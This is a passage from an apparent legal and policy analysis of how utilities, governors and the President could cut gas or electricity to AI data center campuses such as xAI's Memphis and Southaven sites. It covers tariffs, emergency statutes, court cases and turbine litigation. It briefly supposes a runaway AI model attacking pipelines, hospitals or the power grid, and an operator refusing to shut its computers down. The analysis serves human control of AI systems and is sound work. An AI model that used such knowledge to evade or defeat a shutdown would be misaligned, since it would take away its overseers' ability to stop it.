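- **A hazard.** It will do the same if, in its own opinion, continuing the service could create an unsafe or hazardous condition for any person or property.
- **An emergency.** It can interrupt any customer, regardless of the usual priorities, when an emergency that justifies this exists or is imminent.

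MLGW would be safest if it relied on an outside order. The manual doesn't define which authorities have jurisdiction, but a court with power over MLGW would surely count, and so would a governor using emergency powers. The state utility commission probably would not count, except on pipeline safety, because Tennessee exempts city-owned utilities from most state utility regulation.

The hazard provision is broad if read literally, since it covers danger to "any person" and leaves the judgment to MLGW. But the provisions around it deal with faulty appliances, tampering and the safety of the distribution system. A court might therefore decide that the hazard has to come from the gas or electricity itself, as it probably would with PHMSA's powers, and MLGW's lawyers would be wary of being the first to test this.

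All three provisions also cover electricity, so MLGW could use them to cut off Colossus 1's grid power along with its gas.

#### Could the board have said no?

According to the Memphis Flyer, the NAACP made the narrower argument that MLGW's charter and manual give its board a say over new infrastructure. The manual lets the board refuse or postpone any extension or improvement of the gas system, and set the terms of service "in any particular case". The NAACP (2025) also objected that MLGW had told TVA that xAI's request needed no approval from the board or the city council.

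The NAACP's reading of the manual seems better on this point. The board could probably have refused to provide the 8-inch tap or attached conditions to it. That power is much less useful now that xAI has the tap, but it would matter again for any request for a larger supply, such as xAI's request at Colossus 2.

The board can also rewrite the manual at any time. It could name the officials who may order an emergency cut-off and the evidence they must provide. Doing so in advance would be much easier than arguing about the word "hazardous" during an emergency.

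#### What the gas tariffs add

MLGW has said only that xAI pays the "prevailing commercial rate" for gas, which doesn't identify the tariff. Three of its tariffs could apply to a customer this large.

MLGW's *Schedule G-10 & G-12* (2022) lets the utility stop deliveries to customers with interruptible service "whenever, in the opinion of the Division [MLGW], the interruption is necessary". MLGW has to give only an hour's notice, which it can do by phone. If xAI has this kind of service, MLGW has an unusually easy way to stop selling it gas.

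The tariff has a large gap, though, because during an interruption the customer can switch temporarily to MLGW's *Schedule FT* (2022), under which MLGW carries gas that the customer has bought elsewhere. To stop xAI from getting gas this way, MLGW would have to restrict the transport as well. It can order transport customers to change how much gas they take, for reasons that include anything it considers necessary "in the Division's sole judgment". But it designed these orders to keep the gas system stable, and xAI would argue that they can't be used for anything else.

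A customer that keeps taking gas during an interruption has to pay $2.50 per hundred cubic feet, plus another $10 on anything above 10% of its daily contract amount. If xAI had contracted for enough gas to run its 15 turbines at full output and kept running them, the charges would be roughly $5 million to $10 million a day. Anthropic pays more than $40 million a day for chips at the two Colossus sites, so xAI might decide to pay. MLGW could then cut off all gas service at that meter.

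If xAI instead buys firm service under MLGW's *Schedules G-8 & G-9* (2024), it has a written contract that lasts at least a year and sets a daily maximum. MLGW could then stop deliveries only on one of the grounds in its manual.

#### Notice and the *Craft* case

MLGW is part of the city government, so the Constitution limits how it can cut customers off. The leading case involved MLGW itself. Willie and Mary Craft bought a former duplex in Memphis that still had two sets of gas and electric meters. MLGW sent them two bills a month and cut them off five times for nonpayment. Mary Craft went to MLGW's offices several times, but nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation.

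The Crafts won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). The Court reasoned that because Tennessee law lets a utility end service only for good cause, a customer's claim to continued service is a kind of property. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state or city to take property without due process, so MLGW had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them put their case to an employee who could correct it.

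xAI would have the same right, but it would not slow MLGW down much. The Court did not require a trial or even a formal hearing. MLGW could probably meet the standard by calling xAI, explaining the reason for the cut-off and letting the company's lawyers respond to a senior official the same day. One reason the Court gave for requiring a procedure inside the utility was that few families would hire a lawyer over a small bill. xAI could have lawyers in front of a judge within hours.

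In an emergency, MLGW could probably shut off xAI's gas before hearing its objections. *Craft* was about unpaid bills, which can wait, but the Supreme Court has allowed governments to act first when waiting would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let the city seize food without a prior hearing when inspectors thought the food was rotten. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public, and that gave the owner a prompt chance to object afterward. MLGW would need real evidence of danger and would have to offer xAI a similar chance.

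Following the proper procedure would not protect MLGW if its reason for cutting off the gas were invalid. The Court noted that under Tennessee law, a utility that wrongly cuts off a customer over a disputed bill has to pay damages. MLGW's manual says that neither it nor the city is liable for interruptions, but xAI would argue that this doesn't cover a deliberate, unlawful cut-off. xAI's losses could be tens of millions of dollars a day. An order from a court or the governor would protect MLGW much better than its own opinion that an AI model was dangerous.

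Private gas companies don't have to meet the *Craft* standard. The Supreme Court held in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) that a privately owned utility is not acting as the government when it cuts off a customer, even if the state regulates it heavily. So Energy Transfer would be bound mainly by its contract and state law. But if Texas ordered the cut-off, the state would owe the campus due process.

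### Southaven: Mississippi's gas and Tennessee's computers

The Mississippi Public Service Commission could affect xAI's gas supply at Southaven only if a privately owned gas utility or an intrastate pipeline company provides it. The commission could then set the order in which customers lose gas in a shortage, or approve a rule that lets the supplier disconnect a dangerous customer. Either step would require hearings and written orders, and the commission would face the same objection as the Railroad Commission, that its job is to regulate gas service, not computing.

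The commission probably has little authority over the power plant itself, because a public utility is normally a company that serves the public, and xAI's subsidiary makes electricity for xAI.

Mississippi could still act against the plant directly, for example by suspending its air permit. This would stop the plant from burning gas in Mississippi, but any computing in Tennessee that ran on grid power or on turbines there could continue.

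A Mississippi ban would be easier to defend in court if it stopped the whole plant rather than only the power going to Tennessee. State officials might want to let the plant keep running for the data centers xAI plans in Southaven itself. But New Hampshire tried something similar when it sought to keep cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents, and the Supreme Court held in *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982) that a state can't do this without permission from Congress.

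If Tennessee can't cut off the gas, it could cut off the electricity instead. The power from Southaven has to cross the state line to reach Colossus 2, so a Tennessee order could require whoever controls the lines to disconnect them on the Tennessee side. Disconnecting them would stop that supply instantly. If the switches are on xAI's property and xAI refused, officials would have to enter the site.

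### Governors' emergency powers

All three governors can declare an emergency and then give orders that no regulator could. Tennessee's governor has the clearest authority over gas. The Congressional Research Service's *Tennessee Emergency Management and Homeland Security Statutory Authorities Summarized* lists control over utilities and the use of local governments' resources among the governor's powers. MLGW belongs to a local government, so both powers would apply to it. Florida's emergency law, which shares much of its wording with Tennessee's, lets the governor limit or suspend "gas and water mains" in the public interest. Tennessee's law probably gives its governor much the same power.

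The governor would not need to wait for the legislature. The Tennessee Attorney General advised in 2024 that the governor's power to call a special session does not limit the emergency powers that lawmakers have already delegated.

Tennessee mayors have a weaker power. In a local civil emergency, they can stop the sale or distribution of gasoline and other flammable liquids, according to Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 38-9-104* (2026). That doesn't cover pipeline gas, but it might cover diesel deliveries if xAI tried to run generators after losing its gas.

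The governor of Texas has no explicit power over gas mains, but can use private property to cope with a disaster and restrict the sale or transport of "combustibles". Natural gas is combustible, but the same restriction covers alcohol and explosives, so a court might decide that lawmakers meant it for shops and trucks rather than pipelines. Using the private-property power to take temporary control of Energy Transfer's valve at the Abilene lateral would probably be easier to defend.

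Texas also defines a disaster to include a "cybersecurity event", which would fit a model breaking into hospitals or water systems in the state well. Training a model the government had forbidden would qualify only if the governor could show an imminent threat of severe harm. Mississippi's emergency law covers "man-made" and "technological" disasters that local officials can't control, and it lets the governor use private property. Either governor would have trouble declaring a disaster at home if all the harm was in other states.

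The best precedent for a governor redirecting gas is Texas Governor Greg Abbott's order during the 2021 winter storm, which required that gas be offered to power plants in the state before it was shipped out of state. Critics said the order unlawfully interfered with interstate commerce. It expired after four days, apparently before any court had ruled on it. An order to close an intrastate lateral serving one campus would be easier to defend, since it would not withhold gas from other states.

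An emergency declaration would not remove the problem of preemption. If a governor ordered Texas Gas to stop serving Southaven, the company could face a FERC penalty and a lawsuit from xAI for obeying. It would probably ask a federal court what to do, which could take days.

A state might also have to compensate the owners of property it took. Under Justia's *2010 Tennessee Code* (2010), the governor can "commandeer" private property, subject to any legal requirement for compensation, and Texas law has a similar condition. If a state took over a pipeline valve for a week, the pipeline company's losses might be modest, but the data center could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and its lawyers would argue that the state had effectively taken the computers too. The state would be less likely to owe compensation if it limited utility service in an emergency than if it formally seized property.

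Governors may also be able to close the campus itself. Tennessee's governor can control who enters an emergency area and who occupies the buildings there, and Texas law is similar. These powers could give police a legal basis to enter and switch off the power.

### How states have been leaning

A state's power to stop a campus is of little use if the state doesn't want to use it, and several states have been competing for these projects. South Carolina gave up a chance to review one on August 27, 2026, when its Public Service Commission ruled that a data center in Spartanburg did not need state approval under the Utility Siting Act to build its own gas plant. The commission reasoned that the plant would not export power to the grid for public use, according to News From The States' *Spartanburg data center not subject to public power plant rules* (2026).

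NorthMark Strategies and its subsidiary Valara are building the $2.8 billion campus in a former Kohler factory. They first got a permit for 24 gas generators of 2 MW each. In March 2026 they asked to add 11 turbines, which would bring the plant to 457 MW, nine times its original size. The vote was unanimous, but one commissioner, who had supported the project as a county councilman, did not take part.

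The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, said the decision would let companies build power plants of any size without the commission's oversight. That is only slightly exaggerated, because the plant still needs an air permit, but environmental regulators look mainly at pollution, while the siting process weighs a plant's overall costs and benefits. Valara said it had asked regulators only to read the law as written. The commission may well have been right about the law, which the legislature wrote for utilities that serve the public.

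The ruling also removes a convenient opportunity to plan for a shutdown. A state that had to approve a campus's power plant could attach shutdown conditions to its approval, like the ones FERC could put in a pipeline's certificate. Ohio can still do this, because its siting board reviews plants like the ones Williams is building for Meta. South Carolina's legislature would have to change the law to restore that opportunity.

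Resistance has come more often from local governments and individual officials, as when New Mexico refused to let the Green Chile pipeline cross state land. Two days before the South Carolina ruling, Spartanburg County's zoning officials rejected another company's data center, and the county council was considering a one-year moratorium on new ones. A moratorium can keep a campus from being built, but it would not give the county control over the gas supply of one already running.

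## What do the President's emergency powers allow?

No federal emergency power clearly lets the President cut off a data center's gas because of what its computers are doing. Two laws from 1978 let the President order large plants to stop burning gas, but only during an energy shortage. Broader powers over defense supplies and foreign threats might cover an AI emergency, depending on the facts. If the President gave an order that no law supported, a court would probably overturn it, but the turbines might stop before the court ruled.

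### Two bans on burning gas

Congress passed both laws after years of gas shortages, during which the federal regulator had begun to ration pipeline gas. Both bans apply to the plant that burns the gas, so who owns the pipeline and whether it crosses a state line matter much less than they do at FERC.

#### The ban for plants that can burn oil

The first ban is in section 717z of title 15 of the U.S. Code. To use it, the President has to declare a natural gas supply emergency, which requires a severe shortage, present or imminent, that endangers "high-priority uses" in at least one region. Those uses are homes, businesses that burn less than 50,000 cubic feet of gas on their day of highest use, and any other use if the President decides that cutting it off would endanger life, health or property. The emergency ends after 120 days unless the President extends it.

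During the emergency, the President can forbid a plant to burn gas, or limit how much it burns, if it meets three conditions:

- It can burn petroleum products without damaging its equipment or disrupting its operations.
- Petroleum products will be available to it for as long as the order lasts.
- A significant amount of the gas it gives up could reach people on an interstate pipeline who need it for high-priority uses.

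This ban would do almost nothing to stop computers, because any plant that meets the first two conditions can keep running on oil. It might cover the five turbines at Abilene that may get permission to burn diesel. Nothing suggests that the turbines at Southaven or Colossus 1 can burn diesel, so the ban probably wouldn't apply to them. Under the 1973 curtailment ranking, a plant counted as able to switch fuels even if it had not bought the equipment, but section 717z seems to require equipment that already works.

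Before a final judgment, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can pause an order under the section, and only after an opportunity for a hearing. This would help a government that wants to act quickly, because a campus could not seek a pause from a friendlier judge in Texas or Mississippi.

#### The ban that also covers oil

The second ban is in section 8374 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Emergency authorities*. Under it, the President can forbid the use of gas, petroleum or both, whether or not a plant can switch fuels. At Abilene, an order covering both could stop the diesel generators as well as the turbines.

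The trigger is much harder to meet. The President has to declare a "severe energy supply interruption", which the U.S. Code defines as a national energy shortage of significant scope and duration that may do major harm to national safety or the economy. A gas shortage in one region would therefore not be enough. The shortage also has to result from a loss of petroleum supplies, sabotage, terrorism or an act of God.

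The President's emergency powers might cover an AI attack on the energy supply. A model that broke into the control systems of many pipelines and refineries could cause a national energy shortage, and a court would probably accept that this was sabotage. The President could then forbid the data center campus that runs the model from burning gas. The President could not impose this ban if the model attacked hospitals or banks but left energy companies alone.

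The President has to issue the order personally and report it to Congress within five days. The order expires when the shortage ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and Congress can review any extension.

Both bans would require the plant's operator to stop burning fuel but would leave the gas supply connected. An operator that had already refused to shut down its computers might refuse this too. The government would then have to ask a court to enforce the order, or use a different power to stop the gas before it reaches the plant.

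### Would an AI campus's turbines count?

Both bans apply to an "electric powerplant" or a "major fuel-burning installation", as defined in U.S. Congress' *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978* (1978).

To count as an electric powerplant, a plant must generate power "for purposes of sale or exchange", as Chevron's planned plant for Microsoft would. A plant whose owner uses all the electricity itself would not qualify, but it would still be a major fuel-burning installation if it burned enough fuel, because that definition doesn't depend on how the output is used. At Southaven, MZX Tech owns the turbines and its parent, xAI, uses the power. The turbines are a powerplant if MZX Tech sells xAI the power, and an installation if it hands the power over without selling it. A ban could cover the turbines in either case, subject to its other conditions.

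#### The size test

A single turbine is big enough if it can burn at least 100 million Btu of fuel an hour. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1981), the Energy Department calculates this rate by multiplying the turbine's rated output in kilowatts by 3,412, the number of Btu in a kilowatt-hour, and dividing by the turbine's efficiency.

| | 16 MW turbine | 35 MW turbine |
|---|---|---|
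| Energy in the electricity it makes | 54.6 million Btu an hour | 119.4 million Btu an hour |
| Fuel it burns at 34% efficiency | 161 million Btu an hour | 351 million Btu an hour |
| Efficiency it would need to escape the test | More than 54.6% | Impossible |

A turbine that doesn't reuse its exhaust heat is usually 30% to 42% efficient, so both machines easily pass. Even the 13 MW turbines at Southaven would burn about 130 million Btu an hour.

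A single gas engine is too small to meet the threshold of 250 million Btu an hour. Each of the 4.25 MW engines at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus burns about 35 million. But units at the same site also count if together they can burn 250 million, and more than five hundred of these engines would burn at least 17 billion. The Energy Department has excluded units below 100 million Btu an hour from the definition of a powerplant, but its current rules contain no such exclusion for installations, the category that covers engines.

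Fuel cells don't appear in either definition, so Project Jupiter's switch from turbines to fuel cells probably also means that neither ban applies to it.

#### Turbines on trailers

Both definitions require a "stationary" unit, and neither the act nor the department's rules define the word. The temporary turbines at Southaven sit on flatbed trailers, so xAI could argue that they aren't stationary.

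The government would probably have the better argument. A turbine that generates power in one place for a year is stationary in the ordinary sense, and Congress more likely meant to exclude the engines of ships and vehicles. Still, a judge would have little guidance. The question would not arise for the 41 permanent turbines that xAI is building.

#### "Primary energy source"

The second ban applies only when a plant uses gas or oil "as a primary energy source", and this phrase creates problems for both kinds of plant. The definition Congress passed in 1978 covered the fuel used by powerplants and installations, but the current one mentions only powerplants. Notes in the U.S. Code show that amendments in 1987 also removed installations from a neighboring section. A campus could argue that Congress no longer wanted to regulate installations, but Congress left them in the ban itself, so a court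 would probably give the phrase its ordinary meaning.

For powerplants, the definition leaves out the fuel needed to start a unit, test it and keep its flame steady. The department's rules automatically set that amount at 25% of the unit's annual fuel. An order lasts at most 90 days, slightly less than 25% of a year, so a plant that normally runs at full output could keep running throughout the order and claim that all its fuel is exempt. A court would probably reject that claim, but the department would be wise to fix the rule before anyone needs the ban.

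### Sending the gas to someone else

The 1978 laws also let the President redirect gas, which could keep gas from reaching a campus whose operator refused to cooperate. These powers are in Part A in the U.S. Code. The President can use them after declaring a natural gas supply emergency, on almost the same grounds as for the first ban.

Purchases come first. The President can let interstate pipelines and the utilities they serve buy emergency gas from producers and intrastate companies, on contracts of up to four months, and can order other pipelines to carry it. If that isn't enough, the President can take gas from other users and companies in a fixed order:

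1. gas that a plant can't burn because of the first ban
2. gas from an interstate pipeline's general supply, if a governor has reported a shortage that state powers can't deal with
3. gas that users own themselves

The second step would probably produce much less gas than Congress expected, because interstate pipelines now mostly carry gas that belongs to other companies. The third step could matter more for an AI campus that buys its own gas and pays a pipeline to deliver it.

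Before a company can receive gas under any of these steps, it must order an end to all its deliveries for lower-priority uses. A campus could therefore lose its supply even if nobody took the campus's own gas. If Memphis ran short in a freeze, MLGW would have to stop supplying Colossus 1 before it could receive any emergency gas. xAI could avoid this only if the President decided that cutting off the data center would endanger life, health or property.

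A company that obeys an allocation order has a defense if a customer sues it for breach of contract, and the order overrides conflicting state rationing plans. The President has to declare the emergency, but a 1980 executive order printed in the U.S. Code delegates the remaining duties to the Energy Secretary.

### What the government did in 1977

Congress based these powers on a temporary law that it passed during the very cold winter of 1976–77. The Senate took up the bill on January 26, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on February 2. The *Emergency Natural Gas Act of 1977* let the President order interstate pipelines to deliver gas to one another. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of $25,000 a day, and no court could pause an order before reaching a final judgment.

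Carter declared an emergency the same day. According to *Proclamation 4485* (Carter, 1977), some pipeline companies were close to cutting off homes while others had more than enough gas. *Executive Order 11969* (Carter, 1977) put the chairman of the Federal Power Commission in charge and let him delegate the work to other officials.

The chairman never used the power to force deliveries. *Emergency Natural Gas Purchases* (Staats, 1978), a review by Congress's chief auditor, found that voluntary sales supplied the gas. The law let intrastate companies sell to interstate pipelines without coming under federal regulation, and buyers could pay up to $2.25 per MMBtu without advance approval. Regulated interstate prices the year before were at most about $1.42. Gas soon began moving from the West to the East.

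The emergency ended on April 1, but purchases continued until the end of July and reached about 147 billion cubic feet. That was enough to heat 1.4 million homes for a year. The turbines that were at Southaven in July 2026 would burn the same amount in a little over 11 months at full output.

The chairman had more trouble keeping this gas from low-priority users, such as factories that could burn oil. He took 20 days to forbid emergency purchases by companies that were also supplying these users. By then, three pipeline companies supplying such users had bought more than 7 billion cubic feet. He then approved 24 exceptions covering nearly 18 billion more, some against his staff's advice.

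The response to the 1977 gas shortage is a good precedent for moving gas quickly, but not for forcing a plant to stop. It also suggests that a government may not need its compulsory powers if companies can make money by cooperating. Pipeline companies would have no such reason to cut off an AI campus, because it pays for gas every day.

#### Uses since 1977

No president appears to have used either ban on burning gas. The closest later example, an order issued during California's energy crisis, also kept gas flowing to a customer. In January 2001, gas sellers feared that the utility Pacific Gas and Electric could not pay its bills. The Clinton administration ordered them to keep supplying it, and the Bush administration extended the order into February. Both relied on the Defense Production Act and, it seems, on the emergency purchase powers of 1978.

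### The general emergency powers

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defense orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so stopping an attack on hospitals or the power grid could qualify. Stopping a training run that had not yet harmed anyone would be harder to justify on that basis.

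The Energy Secretary exercises these powers over energy. The department's rules allow an allocation order to prohibit the use of a material or divert it from one purpose to another. Read by itself, this wording would let the Secretary order Energy Transfer to stop delivering gas to Abilene.

But the same rules treat allocation as a way to deal with scarcity. The department may use it when priority orders can't secure enough supply for defense needs or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. If the pipeline had plenty of gas, the government would have to explain who needed the campus's share. It could change the rules, but a court might still hold that "allocate" means sharing something out among users, as the gas regulator did in the 1970s.

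The government might also try to cut off the gas by using a priority order to buy all the capacity on the lateral pipeline that serves the campus, then leaving the pipe empty. A judge would want to know how that served a defense purpose.

A big practical advantage of the act is that it protects companies from damages claims for obeying an order, which would reassure a pipeline company. However, Congress renews the act's main powers for only a few years at a time, so the government would have to check that they were in force.

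#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, to impose economic sanctions. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. After declaring a national emergency, the President can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

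If the President blocked the operator of a data center campus, American companies, including the operator's gas supplier, electric utility and internet provider, would generally have to stop doing business with it. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so most companies would obey within hours.

The law would fit best if a foreign government had taken control of a model at an American campus or was renting chips there for an attack. It would fit badly if an American company had simply lost control of its own model. A foreign interest in the property might be easier to show, since the Japanese company SoftBank is a partner in Stargate. But the threat itself would also have to come substantially from abroad, and having a foreign investor wouldn't meet that requirement.

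In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't allow the President to impose tariffs, even though it lets the President "regulate" imports. A judge might be just as skeptical of using this sanctions law against a domestic power plant.

#### The Federal Power Act

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency. In May 2025 the Secretary used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date, and has since renewed the order several times. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used it to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers.

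The section covers emergencies that result from electricity or fuel shortages "or other causes", so some AI emergencies might trigger it. But it authorizes the Secretary to order the generation and transmission of electricity, with no mention of shutting down a working plant.

The Secretary could perhaps order a campus to send its electricity to the grid instead of to its chips. Such an order would require wires able to carry the power out and an operator willing to obey, so it would do nothing at an off-grid campus. The section could even hinder a cut-off. If a governor closed a campus's gas supply during an electricity shortage, the Secretary might order the plant to keep generating for the grid.

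Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is better suited to an attack by an AI model. It lets the President declare a "grid security emergency" when a malicious electronic act threatens equipment essential to the grid's reliability. The Energy Secretary can then give emergency orders to companies that own, operate or use critical parts of the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

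If a model at Abilene were attacking the grid, the Secretary could probably use this power to disconnect the campus. That would cut off its main source of electricity, but its gas turbines could still run. The section doesn't give the Secretary authority over gas pipelines, so a government would need some other legal authority to cut off the turbines' gas supply.

### An order without a statute

The leading case on presidential orders that no statute authorizes is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him.

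Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the Court's own. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when it goes against what Congress wants. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a similar seizure power.

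An order to close a pipeline because of a dangerous AI model would probably fall between cases where Congress has been silent and cases where it has opposed the President's action. The campus operator would argue that Congress has passed several laws on emergency gas supplies and tied them to shortages, and that those limits would mean little if presidents could cut off a plant whenever they thought it necessary. The government would answer that Congress was concerned with unheated homes in the 1970s and has never rejected a power to stop dangerous computing. The operator seems to have the better argument, at least while the danger is only predicted.

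An attack already under way would be different. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court accepted that a president can respond to an armed attack without waiting for Congress. If a foreign state were using a model at an American campus to shut down power stations, a court might let the President act on the same basis. It is much less clear whether a court would treat a runaway model that no enemy was directing as an armed attack.

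Truman's order remained in effect for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. A modern court could act within a day or two, but turbines without gas may stop in minutes. If the pipeline company obeyed, an illegal order could therefore end an attack before any judge reviewed the order. The company would have good reason to hesitate, because an invalid order might not protect it from a lawsuit by the campus or a penalty from FERC.

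A president who could wait a few days could ask Congress for the missing power. In 1977 Congress passed an emergency gas law in about a week. A short law allowing the President to stop gas deliveries to a named campus would raise its own constitutional questions, but it would put the order in Jackson's strongest category of presidential authority.

### Who would have to be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. For a gas cut-off, the government could owe anywhere from nothing to tens of millions of dollars a day, depending on how it stopped the supply.

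Taking control of a business can cost the government much more than ordering it to stop operating. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court made it cover some of the mine's operating losses. The government also closed gold mines during the Second World War to free their workers and equipment for more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the gold mines' owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

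A campus that loses its supply because the government has taken someone else's gas could also go uncompensated. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, which left a customer with a valuable contract and no steel. The Supreme Court decided that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the customer no compensation.

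Whether the government must pay a campus for cutting its gas may depend on what the campus owns. During the First World War, the government took over the power supply at Niagara Falls, which shut a paper mill for about ten months. The mill owned a right to use some of the water, and in *International Paper v. United States* (1931) the Supreme Court ordered the government to pay for it. A campus that owned its gas or its lateral pipeline would therefore have a stronger claim to payment than one that only had a contract for deliveries.

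Under the 1978 laws' own payment rules, if the government gives a plant's gas to someone else after applying the first ban, the plant is entitled to full compensation, up to a legal ceiling. The ceiling appears to depend on the extra cost of burning oil. For a 360 MW plant running on diesel at $6 a gallon, it would be less than $4 million a day. A data center of that size would probably earn several times as much, so the payment would fall well short of its losses if the computers had to stop.

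The campus owner's claim for compensation would be weakest if the model were harming people, because governments generally don't have to pay an owner for stopping a use of property that was already unlawful. The government would still want good evidence, since it might have to prove years later that the danger was real.

### How the powers compare

The speeds below assume that officials have prepared the paperwork and that companies obey. The last column covers an AI emergency that has not caused a shortage of fuel or electricity.

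| Power | Trigger | Who the government can order | Speed | Does such an AI emergency fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas ban, section 717z | Severe gas shortage that endangers high-priority uses | Large plants that can burn oil | Days | No |
| Gas and oil ban, section 8374(b) | National energy shortage | Large turbines, boilers and groups of engines, but not fuel cells | Days | No |
| Emergency gas purchases and allocation | Severe gas shortage that endangers high-priority uses | Pipelines, utilities and some owners of gas | Days to weeks | No |
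| Defense Production Act | A national defense need | Most US companies, including pipelines | Days | Arguably, if the AI threatens critical infrastructure |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A threat substantially from abroad | Anyone in the US who deals with the blocked property | Hours | Only with a real foreign link |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | An electricity emergency | Power plants and grid companies | Hours | Probably not, and it can't order a plant to stop |
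| Federal Power Act, section 215A | An attack that threatens the grid | Companies that own, operate or use critical parts of the grid | Hours | Yes, if the AI is attacking the grid, but only for the grid connection |
| The President's own constitutional power | Strongest during an attack on the country | Uncertain | Hours | Probably not, unless an attack is under way |

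## What happened when people tried to stop xAI's turbines in court?

By early November 2026, no court had made xAI turn off a turbine. In Memphis, a threatened lawsuit ended with a county permit for 15 turbines. In Southaven, the NAACP sued in April 2026 and defeated two motions to dismiss its case. But the number of turbines there doubled within months of the filing, and the federal government argued for keeping them running.

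These disputes are the closest anyone has come to testing whether legal action can stop an AI campus's own power plant. The opponents challenged xAI's right to run the turbines, not its gas supply.

### Memphis: a permit after a year without one

xAI started running turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024 without an air permit. The county health department treated them as portable equipment, which could stay for up to 364 days without one.

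The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025 and gave notice in June that it would sue xAI on the NAACP's behalf. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) repeats the center's allegation that at least 35 turbines ran at the site without an air permit.

The county approved 15 permanent turbines about two weeks after the notice. xAI had applied months earlier, so the threat may have hurried the decision rather than caused it. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction, which can remove more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). So the opponents got a smaller, cleaner power plant, but the computers kept running.

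### Southaven: the fleet grew faster than the case

On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president told Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ, that the company planned to install temporary turbines in Southaven. MDEQ replied four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines needed no permit. The agency called them "mobile" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

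The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but for some claims they must give 60 days' notice first. The dates in the table come from *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026), and the turbine counts come from court filings and MDEQ.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Temporary turbines on site |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | The NAACP warns xAI that it will sue | 27 |
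| April 14 | It files the lawsuit | 33 |
| May 6 | It asks for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the turbines while the case continues | At least 33 |
| June 15 | The Justice Department asks to join the case and dismiss it | 57 to 60 |
| Late July | Mississippi agrees to let 13 turbines run past their 12-month limit | 69 |
| September 18 | The Justice Department appeals to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region | About 58 |
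| October 19 | The judge lets the government join but refuses to dismiss the case | About 58 |
| October 30 | The judge rejects xAI's own motion to dismiss | About 58 |

The last three counts subtract the 11 turbines that xAI shut off in August and assume that it added no more.

The plant's generating capacity grew 3.6-fold between the warning in February and the peak in July. The 60-day warning is meant to give a polluter time to comply, but xAI installed six more turbines during that period.

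The possible fines gave xAI little reason to stop. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. If the judge counted each of July's 69 turbines as a separate violation, the fines would come to $8.6 million a day, about a fifth of what Anthropic pays each day for chips at the two Colossus sites.

Mississippi's 12-month limit didn't stop the turbines either. Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that the oldest ones began to reach the limit in August 2026, but MDEQ let some of them run for another five months because the permanent plant was late. In return, the state got an enforceable retirement date for every turbine. More turbines have shut down because of those dates than because of the lawsuit, although xAI might not have accepted the dates without the lawsuit.

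### Is a turbine on a trailer a mobile source?

The case depends mostly on whether these turbines are "stationary" or "mobile". Mississippi's air plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of pollution, and federal courts can enforce the plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it. The plan exempts mobile sources, such as cars and construction machines, whose engines have to meet federal standards at the factory instead.

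The plan doesn't define "mobile", so the NAACP turned to EPA's definition, which covers only three things:

- **Motor vehicles.** These have to propel themselves, and the turbines can't.
- **Nonroad vehicles.** The turbines don't carry anything, so they aren't vehicles of any kind.
- **Nonroad engines.** This category includes portable generators, but it leaves out any engine that has to meet EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover gas turbines that can burn more than 10 million Btu an hour. Every turbine at Southaven is far above that size.

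EPA supported this reading in January 2026, when it updated its standards for gas turbines. It said it had historically regulated turbines, including portable ones, as stationary sources and not as nonroad engines. Under its definition, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't move while it is working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. The update also set looser pollution limits for temporary turbines, which would make little sense if those turbines were not stationary sources.

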